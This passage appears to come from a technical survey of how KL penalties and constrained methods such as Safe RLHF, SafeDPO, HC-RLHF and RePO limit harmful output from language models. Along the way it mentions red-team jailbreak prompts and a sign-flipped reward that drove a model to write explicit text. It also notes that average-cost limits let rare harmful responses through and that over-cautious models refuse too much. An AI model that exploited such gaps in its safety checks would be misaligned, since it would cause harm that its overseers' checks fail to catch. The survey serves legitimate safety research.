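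Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller", although the change in ln β, rather than ln β itself, is proportional to the error. As long as the errors are small, ln β is its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of all past errors. This makes the method an integral controller in the sense that Stooke and colleagues applied to Lagrange multipliers a year later. The update is almost the same as the Lagrangian one, with divergence as the constrained quantity and the target as its limit, except that it multiplies β by a factor, whereas the Lagrangian method adds to the multiplier. Ziegler and colleagues cite no work on constrained decision processes.

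Others reused the controller. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally set the gain K_β to 0.2, and PyTorch provides the controller as a library component, *AdaptiveKLController*. *PowerGenie* (2026) still steers β towards a target divergence to train a model that designs power converters. But according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, most developers went back to a small fixed β or dropped the term, and the library TRL deleted its version of the controller.

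### The other KL term

Ziegler and colleagues trained their models with PPO, one of the algorithms from the Safety Gym comparison. PPO has its own way of limiting divergence, which comes from a separate line of work. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) derived a procedure that guarantees every update improves the policy, then approximated it to get a practical algorithm. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restates the underlying bound for language model agents: the true improvement is at least an estimate based on the old policy's behaviour, minus a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the old one. The penalty is there for the same reason that CPO keeps its updates small.

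*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, tried adjusting the penalty's coefficient β with a crude feedback rule. The rule halved β when the divergence was below its target by more than a factor of 1.5, and doubled β when it was above by more than the same factor. This did worse than clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which became the standard version of PPO. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample.

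Ziegler and colleagues cite the PPO paper, but they cite nothing for the controller. The penalty probably came from KL control, and the idea of adjusting its weight from trust-region research.

A trust region limits divergence from the *previous* policy, so its reference point moves with every update. Only the penalty against a fixed starting model limits the total divergence. If a bell curve shifts steadily in one direction, for example, a hundred steps of 0.01 nats each take it 100 nats from where it began, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance.

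### How much likelier can an event become?

Take any event that one could check for in a response, such as instructions for making a poison. Let p be its probability under the starting model and q its probability under the trained one. The *data-processing inequality* states that sorting outcomes into coarser classes never increases the divergence between two distributions. Sorting responses into those that contain the event and those that don't therefore gives

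q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(π‖ρ)

The largest q that satisfies this is a cap on the new probability.

| KL(π‖ρ) | Cap if p was 1 in 1,000 | Cap if p was 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 1 nat | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| 6 nats | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10 nats | none | 0.76 |

One advantage of the cap over the guarantees for constrained decision processes is that nobody has to define failure. The cap applies to every event at once, including those that no designer thought of. It also lets developers remove bad behaviour, because eliminating an event with probability p requires a divergence of only −ln(1−p) nats, or about 0.001 nats for an event that happened once in a thousand responses.

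However, the cap is very weak at the divergences people have used. Making a one-in-a-thousand event certain takes ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for positive sentiment, which is enough to guarantee any event that started with a probability above about 1 in 22,000. Even their strictest target, 6 nats, lets the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event rise to 91%.

A bug in the same project showed how far a model can move while the penalty is working. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text but still pulled the model towards natural language. Because labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon wrote only those, fluently, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

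The cap also applies only to the average over prompts. A mean divergence of 0.1 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the model is unchanged on the rest. The average is taken over prompts drawn as they were in training, so the cap doesn't cover a user who searches for the prompts where divergence is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference model, in which case the cap limits divergence from that checkpoint rather than from the original model.

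A fixed β sets no target for divergence, but the objective still implies a limit. If the trained model does at least as well as the starting model once the penalty is included, its divergence is at most its gain in reward divided by β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards so that the starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. A gain of one standard deviation therefore permits up to 10 nats of divergence at β = 0.1, and about 33 nats at β = 0.03. A developer who wants to limit harm itself has to add a separate constraint.

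### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert identifies its starting point as the formula for the ideal policy π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Under the usual formula for preferences, only the difference between two rewards matters, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on pairs of responses by minimising

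−ln σ( β ln( π(A|x)/ρ(A|x) ) − β ln( π(B|x)/ρ(B|x) ) )

where A is the preferred response and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

DPO keeps the starting model and the penalty weight β, but has no feedback controller. It doesn't measure how far the model has moved, and β stays at the value the developer chose. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of two points. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of producing A rather than B are e²⁰, or about 485 million, times those of the starting model.

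If the labellers always prefer A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The loss also depends only on the gap, so A can become less likely as long as B's probability falls faster. Lambert describes a variant that adds the ordinary text-prediction loss to keep the preferred response likely in absolute terms. The link between DPO and the KL penalty is therefore exact for ideal preference data and a fully optimised model, but it doesn't cap the divergence of a model trained on a finite set of pairs.

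### Reasoning models without the penalty

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the reward model and checks the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept the KL penalty from RLHF, while some work from 2025 argues for dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

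The cap on event probabilities applies to useful and harmful responses alike. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Training it to solve the problem every time requires a divergence of at least 6.9 nats on that problem, the same minimum as for making a one-in-a-thousand harmful response certain. A limit tight enough to give protection therefore also stops the model from learning hard problems.

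*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* finds a use for the penalty. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, including one that has memorised a single solution. When the penalty is added with a small β, the training target is instead close to the starting model's distribution over correct answers, which preserves the variety of those answers.

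Practice in 2026 is divided. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as common in this kind of training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps it for tasks with checkable answers and leaves it out of the main results for other tasks. One would expect the opposite if the penalty were meant to guard against unreliable rewards. Lambert reports that the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 were trained without it, in GLM-5's case to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that Lambert co-wrote, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero.

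Lambert argues that the penalty can be dropped because a model has fewer ways to exploit a checker than to exploit a reward model, and because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the starting model anyway, since it learns from the model's own samples. That tendency doesn't set a numerical limit on how far the model can diverge from its starting point.

Developers of these agents still limit divergence, but mostly from the version of the model that generated the training text, which can lag behind the version they are updating. This is again a trust-region limit, meant to keep training stable. In TMax, training instabilities were absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and grew once tasks ran past ten.

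## Limits on average harm in language model training

A KL penalty limits both good and bad changes. To limit harm specifically, developers need a separate harm score and a ceiling on it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced both in *Safe RLHF*, using the constrained decision process and the Lagrange multiplier. They describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

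### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and clearly, while another declines and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second less harmful, so a labeller who can only pick the better response has to decide how much each quality counts.

Dai and colleagues had labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Labellers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for each quality. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

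The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, the *cost model*, on the harm labels. A reward model fixes only the differences between scores, but a limit needs a scale with a fixed zero. For a pair in which response A is more harmful than response B, training therefore minimises a loss with three terms:

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A·C(A)) − ln σ(s_B·C(B))

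Here C is the cost, σ is the function from DPO's loss, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. If response A is harmful with a cost of 2 and response B is harmless with a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the harmless response now has a cost of 2 and the loss rises to 2.18. The last two terms therefore set the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero.

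In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero. This fell to 84.5% in the second round and was 85.9% in the third, after the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In those later rounds the model misclassified about one response in seven, and how well a limit on its scores controls harm depends on their accuracy.

### From every response to the average

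Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as

C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model generates.

A standard language model cannot meet this almost-sure limit exactly, because it gives every text a nonzero probability unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens.

The paper remarks that guaranteeing safety for all responses "is not straightforward using RL methods" and replaces the constraint with a limit d on the average:

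E[C(x,y)] ≤ d

Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and the other 10% have a cost of +8. The average cost is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1, so the model satisfies the new constraint, which requires an average of zero or less. But one response in ten badly violates the original constraint. By the cost model's formula, a response with a cost of 8 has a 99.97% probability of being harmful.

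A stricter limit does not remove the problem. If the harmless responses have a cost of −5 instead, the average is −3.7, which meets even a limit of −3. The inequality that uses an average to bound a probability works for costs that count failures and are never negative. Here, a very safe response has a negative cost, which offsets the positive cost of a harmful one. If no response can have a cost below −10, a limit of −3 on the average guarantees only that at most 70% of responses have a positive cost, and a limit of zero guarantees nothing about that share.

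The average is also taken across prompts, so a harmless answer about cooking can offset a harmful answer about weapons. Whether a model meets the limit therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts in training. Later methods replace the average with limits on the probability or severity of harm.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model trained from Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected and labelled new responses, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

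Before the second and third rounds, members of the team attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. In one case, Beaver-v1 declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then suggested a small, concealed knife.

The multiplier update differs slightly from the usual one:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(measured cost − limit)

With α = 0.01, λ = 1 and a cost 2 points over the limit, λ rises by about 2%. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same excess raises it by only 0.2%. The formula keeps λ positive, but a multiplier that has fallen far recovers slowly if harm returns.

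On the evaluation prompts, human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's helpfulness rating was also 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B's, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of the time. These are large gains, but about one in forty of Beaver-v3's responses was still harmful, and the attack prompts in the evaluation set had been aimed at earlier versions of the model.

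Three rounds of new data and new attack prompts also contributed to the fall from 53% to 2%, so it doesn't measure the effect of the multiplier alone. The comparison with seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) is a better test. With GPT-4 as judge, the two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the moving multiplier.

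In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) retested Safe RLHF on newer models while developing a rival method. With Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With Mistral-7B, GPT-4o rated it 8.5 for harmlessness but 3.4 for helpfulness, while the four other methods all scored at least 4.7 for helpfulness. Liang and colleagues say that Safe RLHF can emphasize harmlessness so much that models become overly cautious.

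### The exact solution with a KL penalty

Although the limit on every response was lost, the duality theory survived the move to text in a stronger form than it had for robots. With the robots, several policies could tie at the best multiplier, and some of the tied policies broke the limit. The KL penalty removes those ties. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that for any multiplier λ, the best policy is

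π_λ(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^((r(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

This is the ideal RLHF policy from before, with r − λC in place of r. As before, ρ is the starting model. This policy is the only maximiser because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave in the probabilities.

In the warehouse robot example, adding a KL penalty with a fair coin as the starting policy makes the fair coin the only optimal policy when the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is at its critical value of 0.133. This policy meets the 25-second limit exactly.

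If some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the duality gap is zero over all possible distributions of responses. Finding the best multiplier then means minimising

D(λ) = β·E_x[ ln E_{y∼ρ}[ e^((r − λC)/β) ] ] + λd

over λ ≥ 0. The slope of D is the limit d minus the average cost of π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, which is never negative. D is therefore convex, and raising λ never raises the average cost. However large the language model, the problem has one unknown for each constraint. The inner average is over responses from the starting model, so developers can estimate λ before they train anything.

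Take a single prompt with two possible responses that are equally likely under the starting model. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of +1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Let β = 1 and the limit on average cost be −0.5. If p is the probability of the harmful response, the average cost is 2p − 1, so p can be at most 0.25. The formula for π_λ gives

p/(1−p) = e^((1−λ) − λ) = e^(1−2λ)

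Setting this equal to 1/3 gives λ = (1 + ln 3)/2, or about 1.05. As a check, the expected reward minus the KL divergence is 0.25 − 0.131 = 0.119, which equals D(λ), so the gap is zero.

| λ | Probability of the harmful response | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.46 |
| 1.05 | 25% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 4.7% | −0.91 |
| 7.4 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 |

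The exact solution produces the harmful response a quarter of the time because the limit on average harm requires no lower rate. No finite multiplier reduces the probability to zero.

### What changes when the policy is a network

The theorem assumes that the probability of each response can be set separately. But developers can change only a network's weights, and one change in the weights alters the probabilities of many responses. The problem is no longer concave in the weights, so training may stop far from the best policy for a given λ. Paternain and colleagues needed extra assumptions to bound the same kind of shortfall for constrained decision processes.

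Huang and colleagues point out that the alternating updates in Safe RLHF need not converge even when the underlying problem is convex, and that an imperfectly trained policy gives the wrong signal for updating λ. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) also say that constrained RLHF requires a lot of computation and is often unstable, and they propose a version based on DPO.

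Safe RLHF also lets the weight on the KL penalty change with λ, instead of fixing it at β. It adds half the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1+λ. This is equivalent to maximising r − λC with a KL weight of β(1+λ)/2. At β = 0.1, that weight is 0.1 when λ = 1 but 0.5 when λ = 9, so weighting harm more heavily also penalises the model more for moving away from its starting point. If training settles, it therefore solves the constrained problem for a different β from the one the developer chose, unless λ ends at 1.

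Huang and colleagues avoided the alternating updates. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the starting model, scored them with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, and found λ by minimising D. They then trained the language model once, using a DPO-style loss on preferences generated from the combined score r − λC. Across eight safety targets, the calculation predicted the trained models' average safety scores well, and the models nearly met their constraints. But the predictions and measurements came from the same cost model, so this experiment tests the optimisation, not whether the cost model scores harm accurately.

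They prove that errors in the cost model change the true average harm by at most an amount proportional to the error, but they measure that error on responses from the starting model. If the starting model writes a certain kind of response once in a thousand times, a large error in its predicted cost hardly affects the measured error, even though training may make that kind of response common.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered instability when they applied the method to models that take images as well as text. Ordinary updates to the multiplier λ could make the model collapse, so they put an upper bound on it. During training, λ rose quickly to this bound and stayed there, then oscillated while the cost hovered near its limit, and finally fell to zero.

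Capping λ may make training stable, but it also weakens the constraint. In the two-response example, meeting the limit requires λ = 1.05. With λ capped at 1, the best policy has an average cost of −0.46, which is above the limit of −0.5 however long training continues.

Ji and colleagues report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, based on comparisons judged by GPT-4o in which a score of 0.5 means no change from the starting model. Safety scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across three models and five test sets. On one of those sets, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.58 for safety when trained with the constrained method and 0.96 when trained only for safety, so the constrained method fell well short of the safety that training could have achieved.

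Adjusting the multiplier λ during training again worked better than fixing it. Performance with a fixed λ depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When λ was adjusted, models trained from different starting values of λ all reached win rates of about 70% on both qualities. Yet duality implies that a fixed weight equal to the best multiplier has the same optimum, so the advantage must come from finding a suitable weight or from the path that training takes.

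Good cost models also needed more data than good reward models. With 5,000 labelled comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

### SafeDPO and the return to every response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, object that even small violations may matter in critical applications, and that a limit on average cost does not rule them out. They return to the original constraint on every response. Their derivation replaces the reward of any unsafe response with minus infinity, so the formula for the best policy becomes

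π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-response example, this policy always gives the harmless response. The derivation assumes that the starting model assigns safe responses at least some fixed positive probability on every prompt. If there were no safe responses to choose from, no policy could meet the constraint.

SafeDPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It edits the preference data and then trains with DPO:

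1. If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
3. If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Kim and colleagues prove that the loss on the edited data equals the loss they would get from preferences based on the modified reward. They also add a margin Δ, which requires a wider gap between a safe response and an unsafe one, and prove that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the optimum lies at an infinite gap, with or without the margin. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic because it does not come from the original objective.

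No training run reaches an infinite gap. The loss also covers only the responses in the dataset, about 27,000 pairs in the main experiments. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, and it doesn't control which other responses gain probability as a result. The zero in the formula therefore applies to an ideal policy and isn't guaranteed for a trained model.

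On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues report close to 100% safety, though the model became more conservative. Those tests sampled responses to a fixed set of prompts, so they can show that harm was rare on those prompts but not that its probability was zero.

### Setting the multiplier during generation

The starting model alone determines D(λ), so developers can use the resulting multiplier without training the language model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called LARA in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and found λ by binary search, which works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. To answer a new prompt, the model writes several responses and the software keeps the one with the highest r − λC, a procedure called *best-of-N*.

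Chittepu and colleagues varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 responses each time.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | no solution | |

The method met every achievable limit, but the required multiplier rose steeply near the end of the achievable range. No multiplier could meet a limit of −5, because the method can only select from responses that the frozen model generates.

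Chittepu and colleagues say that λ has an exact interpretation for methods that choose between whole responses, but is a heuristic for methods that steer one token at a time. Strictly, the exact interpretation holds only for responses drawn from π_λ. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, since it always picks the highest-scoring response regardless of β. Exact token-by-token steering would require averaging over every possible continuation after each token, which is intractable.

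They also prove a bound on the error in λ from using a limited sample, but it is far too loose to be useful at the sample sizes they used. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1 and β = 1, then with 20 responses per prompt the bound allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, which can't be off by more than 2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The evidence that the calibration works therefore comes from experiments.

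The limits are harder to interpret here than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model on harmfulness comparisons with the standard preference formula, which does not tie a score of zero to any particular level of harm, so a negative average cost does not show that most responses are harmless. They set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, based on each model's initial average cost.

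In their comparison, Safe RLHF still gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, three years after its publication. LARA with best-of-N was the best of the methods that don't change the model's weights, and roughly matched SafeDPO. Huang and colleagues had earlier ranked their own method above Safe RLHF, using a different judge and different starting models.

The measured effect of λ depends on the judge. When Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models scored the responses, raising λ from zero made them much less harmful, but it made little difference when GPT-4o-mini scored them. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that selecting for a low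 cost score partly finds responses that cost models rate as safer but other judges do not.

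## From average harm to high-probability and almost-sure limits

Safe RLHF limits average harm, so a harmless response with a very negative harm score can offset a harmful one. Some later methods keep this limit but try to make it more certain that the model meets it, while others try to limit the harm of individual responses. This section starts with the weakest guarantee and ends with a purely statistical alternative.

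### A fixed penalty on the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) keeps the limit d on average cost but gives up the moving multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[C] − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty is zero whenever the average is within the limit, so the model gains nothing from being more harmless than required. This makes the choice of λ much easier. In the earlier two-response example, a Lagrange multiplier of 1.05 gave the harmful response exactly the 25% probability that the limit allowed, and a multiplier of 2 pushed it down to 4.7%. With the fixed penalty, any λ above 1.05 gives 25%.

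The theorem behind the method bounds how far the best penalised policy can exceed the limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. After penalties, the best policy must score at least as well as any policy that meets the limit and so has no penalty. Breaking the limit can raise its reward by at most R, so its penalty is at most R and its excess over the limit is at most R/λ. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R and R, but the argument then gives 2R/λ. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal policy and, as they acknowledge, covers only the average.

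The new cost model matters more than the penalty. It is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scores each response from 0 to 1. Because no score is negative, limiting the average score also limits the probability of a high score. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher.

The guarantee still depends heavily on which classifier does the scoring. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, Safe RLHF's own cost model marked 94 as safe. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and human experts also judged 714 of those safe. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model often reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal.

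The CS-RLHF paper also tests both models on 120 new *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but CS-RLHF's own classifier labeled the responses. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, the gap was much smaller, with CS-RLHF winning on harmlessness about 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

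### Testing the average on held-out prompts

A model can meet its limit on the prompts it trained on and exceed it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. They split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train the model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average.
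3. They generate responses to the test prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The procedure comes from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 for learning algorithms that must satisfy a constraint with a chosen probability. With a limit τ on average cost, the guarantee is

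P( E[C] ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random draw of data, and the average inside it still runs over prompts and responses. High confidence therefore doesn't help with the problem of offsetting. Take the earlier model whose average cost was −0.1 although one response in ten had a cost of +8. The standard deviation of its cost is 2.7. With 4,000 test responses and δ = 0.1, the upper bound would typically be about

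−0.1 + 1.28 × 2.7/√4000 = −0.045

The model therefore passes a test with a limit of zero.

In 30 training runs with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result reasonably supports the theorem, though the runs resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the test, so the runs include no case of the test rejecting a bad model. In a second experiment, with one run of Llama-3.2-3B at each of five limits, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

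The guarantee applies to cost as estimated by a learned model, over a particular distribution of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts, and say that changes in language or adversarial users could weaken the guarantee.

### Every policy during training

Both methods so far concern the finished model, but multiplier methods often exceed the limit during training. In November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) proposed a stricter requirement, called SafeX-RLHF, that every policy that runs during training must meet the limits. They argue that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy these intermediate policies.

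Their algorithm uses a *log barrier*. Let mᵢ be the margin by which a policy's expected harmlessness exceeds its i-th threshold. The algorithm maximises

expected reward + η Σᵢ ln mᵢ

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. Its gradient weights each constraint by η/mᵢ, so with η = 0.1, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. This growing weight pushes the policy away before it reaches the boundary.

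The algorithm has to estimate the margins from noisy yes-or-no judgments. It uses the low end of each confidence interval and chooses a step size at which no margin can lose more than half its value in one update. To choose the direction of the update, it also runs slightly altered copies of the policy and collects comparisons between their responses. The theorem guarantees that over T updates, every policy that runs, including these copies, meets every limit with probability at least 1 − Tδ. To keep the chance of any failure to 5% over 300 updates, δ has to be about 0.00017.

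Training must start from a model that already meets every limit with room to spare. Near a boundary, there must always be a parameter change that improves all the constraints at risk. Each limit still applies only to an expected value.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models to simulate human judgments. None of the policies in their three runs had a negative estimated margin, while a multiplier-based method broke the limit in 43.5% of its updates. Their method improved helpfulness less, from 2.39 to 2.74, while the multiplier-based method reached 2.94.

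This experiment changed only eight parameters, yet its settings imply about 157 million simulated judgments for a full run of 300 updates. The number of judgments the theory requires includes a term proportional to the fifth power of the number of parameters. That fifth power is about 33,000 for eight parameters and 10³⁰ for a million, so the proof does not offer a practical way to train a whole language model.

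### The distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the model's full cost distribution and that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The method is called *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD).

The target is *first-order stochastic dominance*. When each model's responses are ranked from least to most costly, the trained model has the safer distribution if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position in the ranking. Equivalently, the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This would protect against rare severe harm as well as common mild harm.

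The constraint they actually impose is weaker. With Q(q) as the cost at position q in the ranking, from 0 to 1, it requires

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

This constraint averages the improvements and counts any worsening as zero. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the trained model's responses have a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and +20 in the other 10%. The average improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the threshold of κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst tenth of responses has become far more harmful.

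The constraint is even weaker than the limit on average cost that it replaces. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any model that lowers its average by κ satisfies the constraint. But a model can satisfy it without doing so, as in the example, where the average fell by only 8.8. Chittepu and colleagues note that the constraint alone doesn't establish dominance, and that their bounds hold only if the deteriorations vanish. They report that the deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges.

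A developer can also give more weight to the worst responses. One option is to average harm over only the most harmful share of responses, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If only the worst tenth counted, the model in the example would fail, because those responses did not improve.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings. The cost model used in training also classified responses as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini compared each model with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

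| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the algebra. Giving more weight to the worst responses helped somewhat, although RAD's win and loss rates had standard deviations of 2 to 8 percentage points across three training runs.

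Even true dominance would only guarantee safety relative to the reference model. The cost model classified 45% of the reference model's responses as unsafe, so a new model could dominate the reference model and still produce unsafe responses 45% of the time.

### Every response

*Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO) goes back to the original constraint that every response should have a cost of at most zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, set negative costs to zero before taking the average:

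maximise E[r] − λ·E[max(0, C)] − β·KL(π‖ρ)

In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and +5. The ordinary average is −2.5, but the rectified average, which replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. CS-RLHF takes the maximum with zero only after averaging, so it would register no violation here. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero, so driving the rectified average to zero is the same as requiring safety almost surely on prompts from the training set, as measured by the cost model.

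This takes the problem outside the duality theory described earlier, which needs a policy that stays strictly below the limit. No policy can have an average rectified cost below zero. Instead of settling at an optimal price, λ in RePO keeps rising as long as any unsafe responses remain:

λ ← min( λ + α·E[max(0, C)], λ_max )

Peng and colleagues added the cap λ_max because λ could otherwise grow too fast to control. But with a cap, harmful responses keep some probability, as they do with any finite multiplier. In the two-response example, the odds of the harmful response are e^(1−λ), so a cap of 5 would leave it with a probability of 1.8%.

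RePO divides each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe ones and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on the rest. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was below zero, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost didn't make the model safer, because it already met the limit, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

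The main comparison shows the same effect, with Dai and colleagues' cost model as the first judge.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
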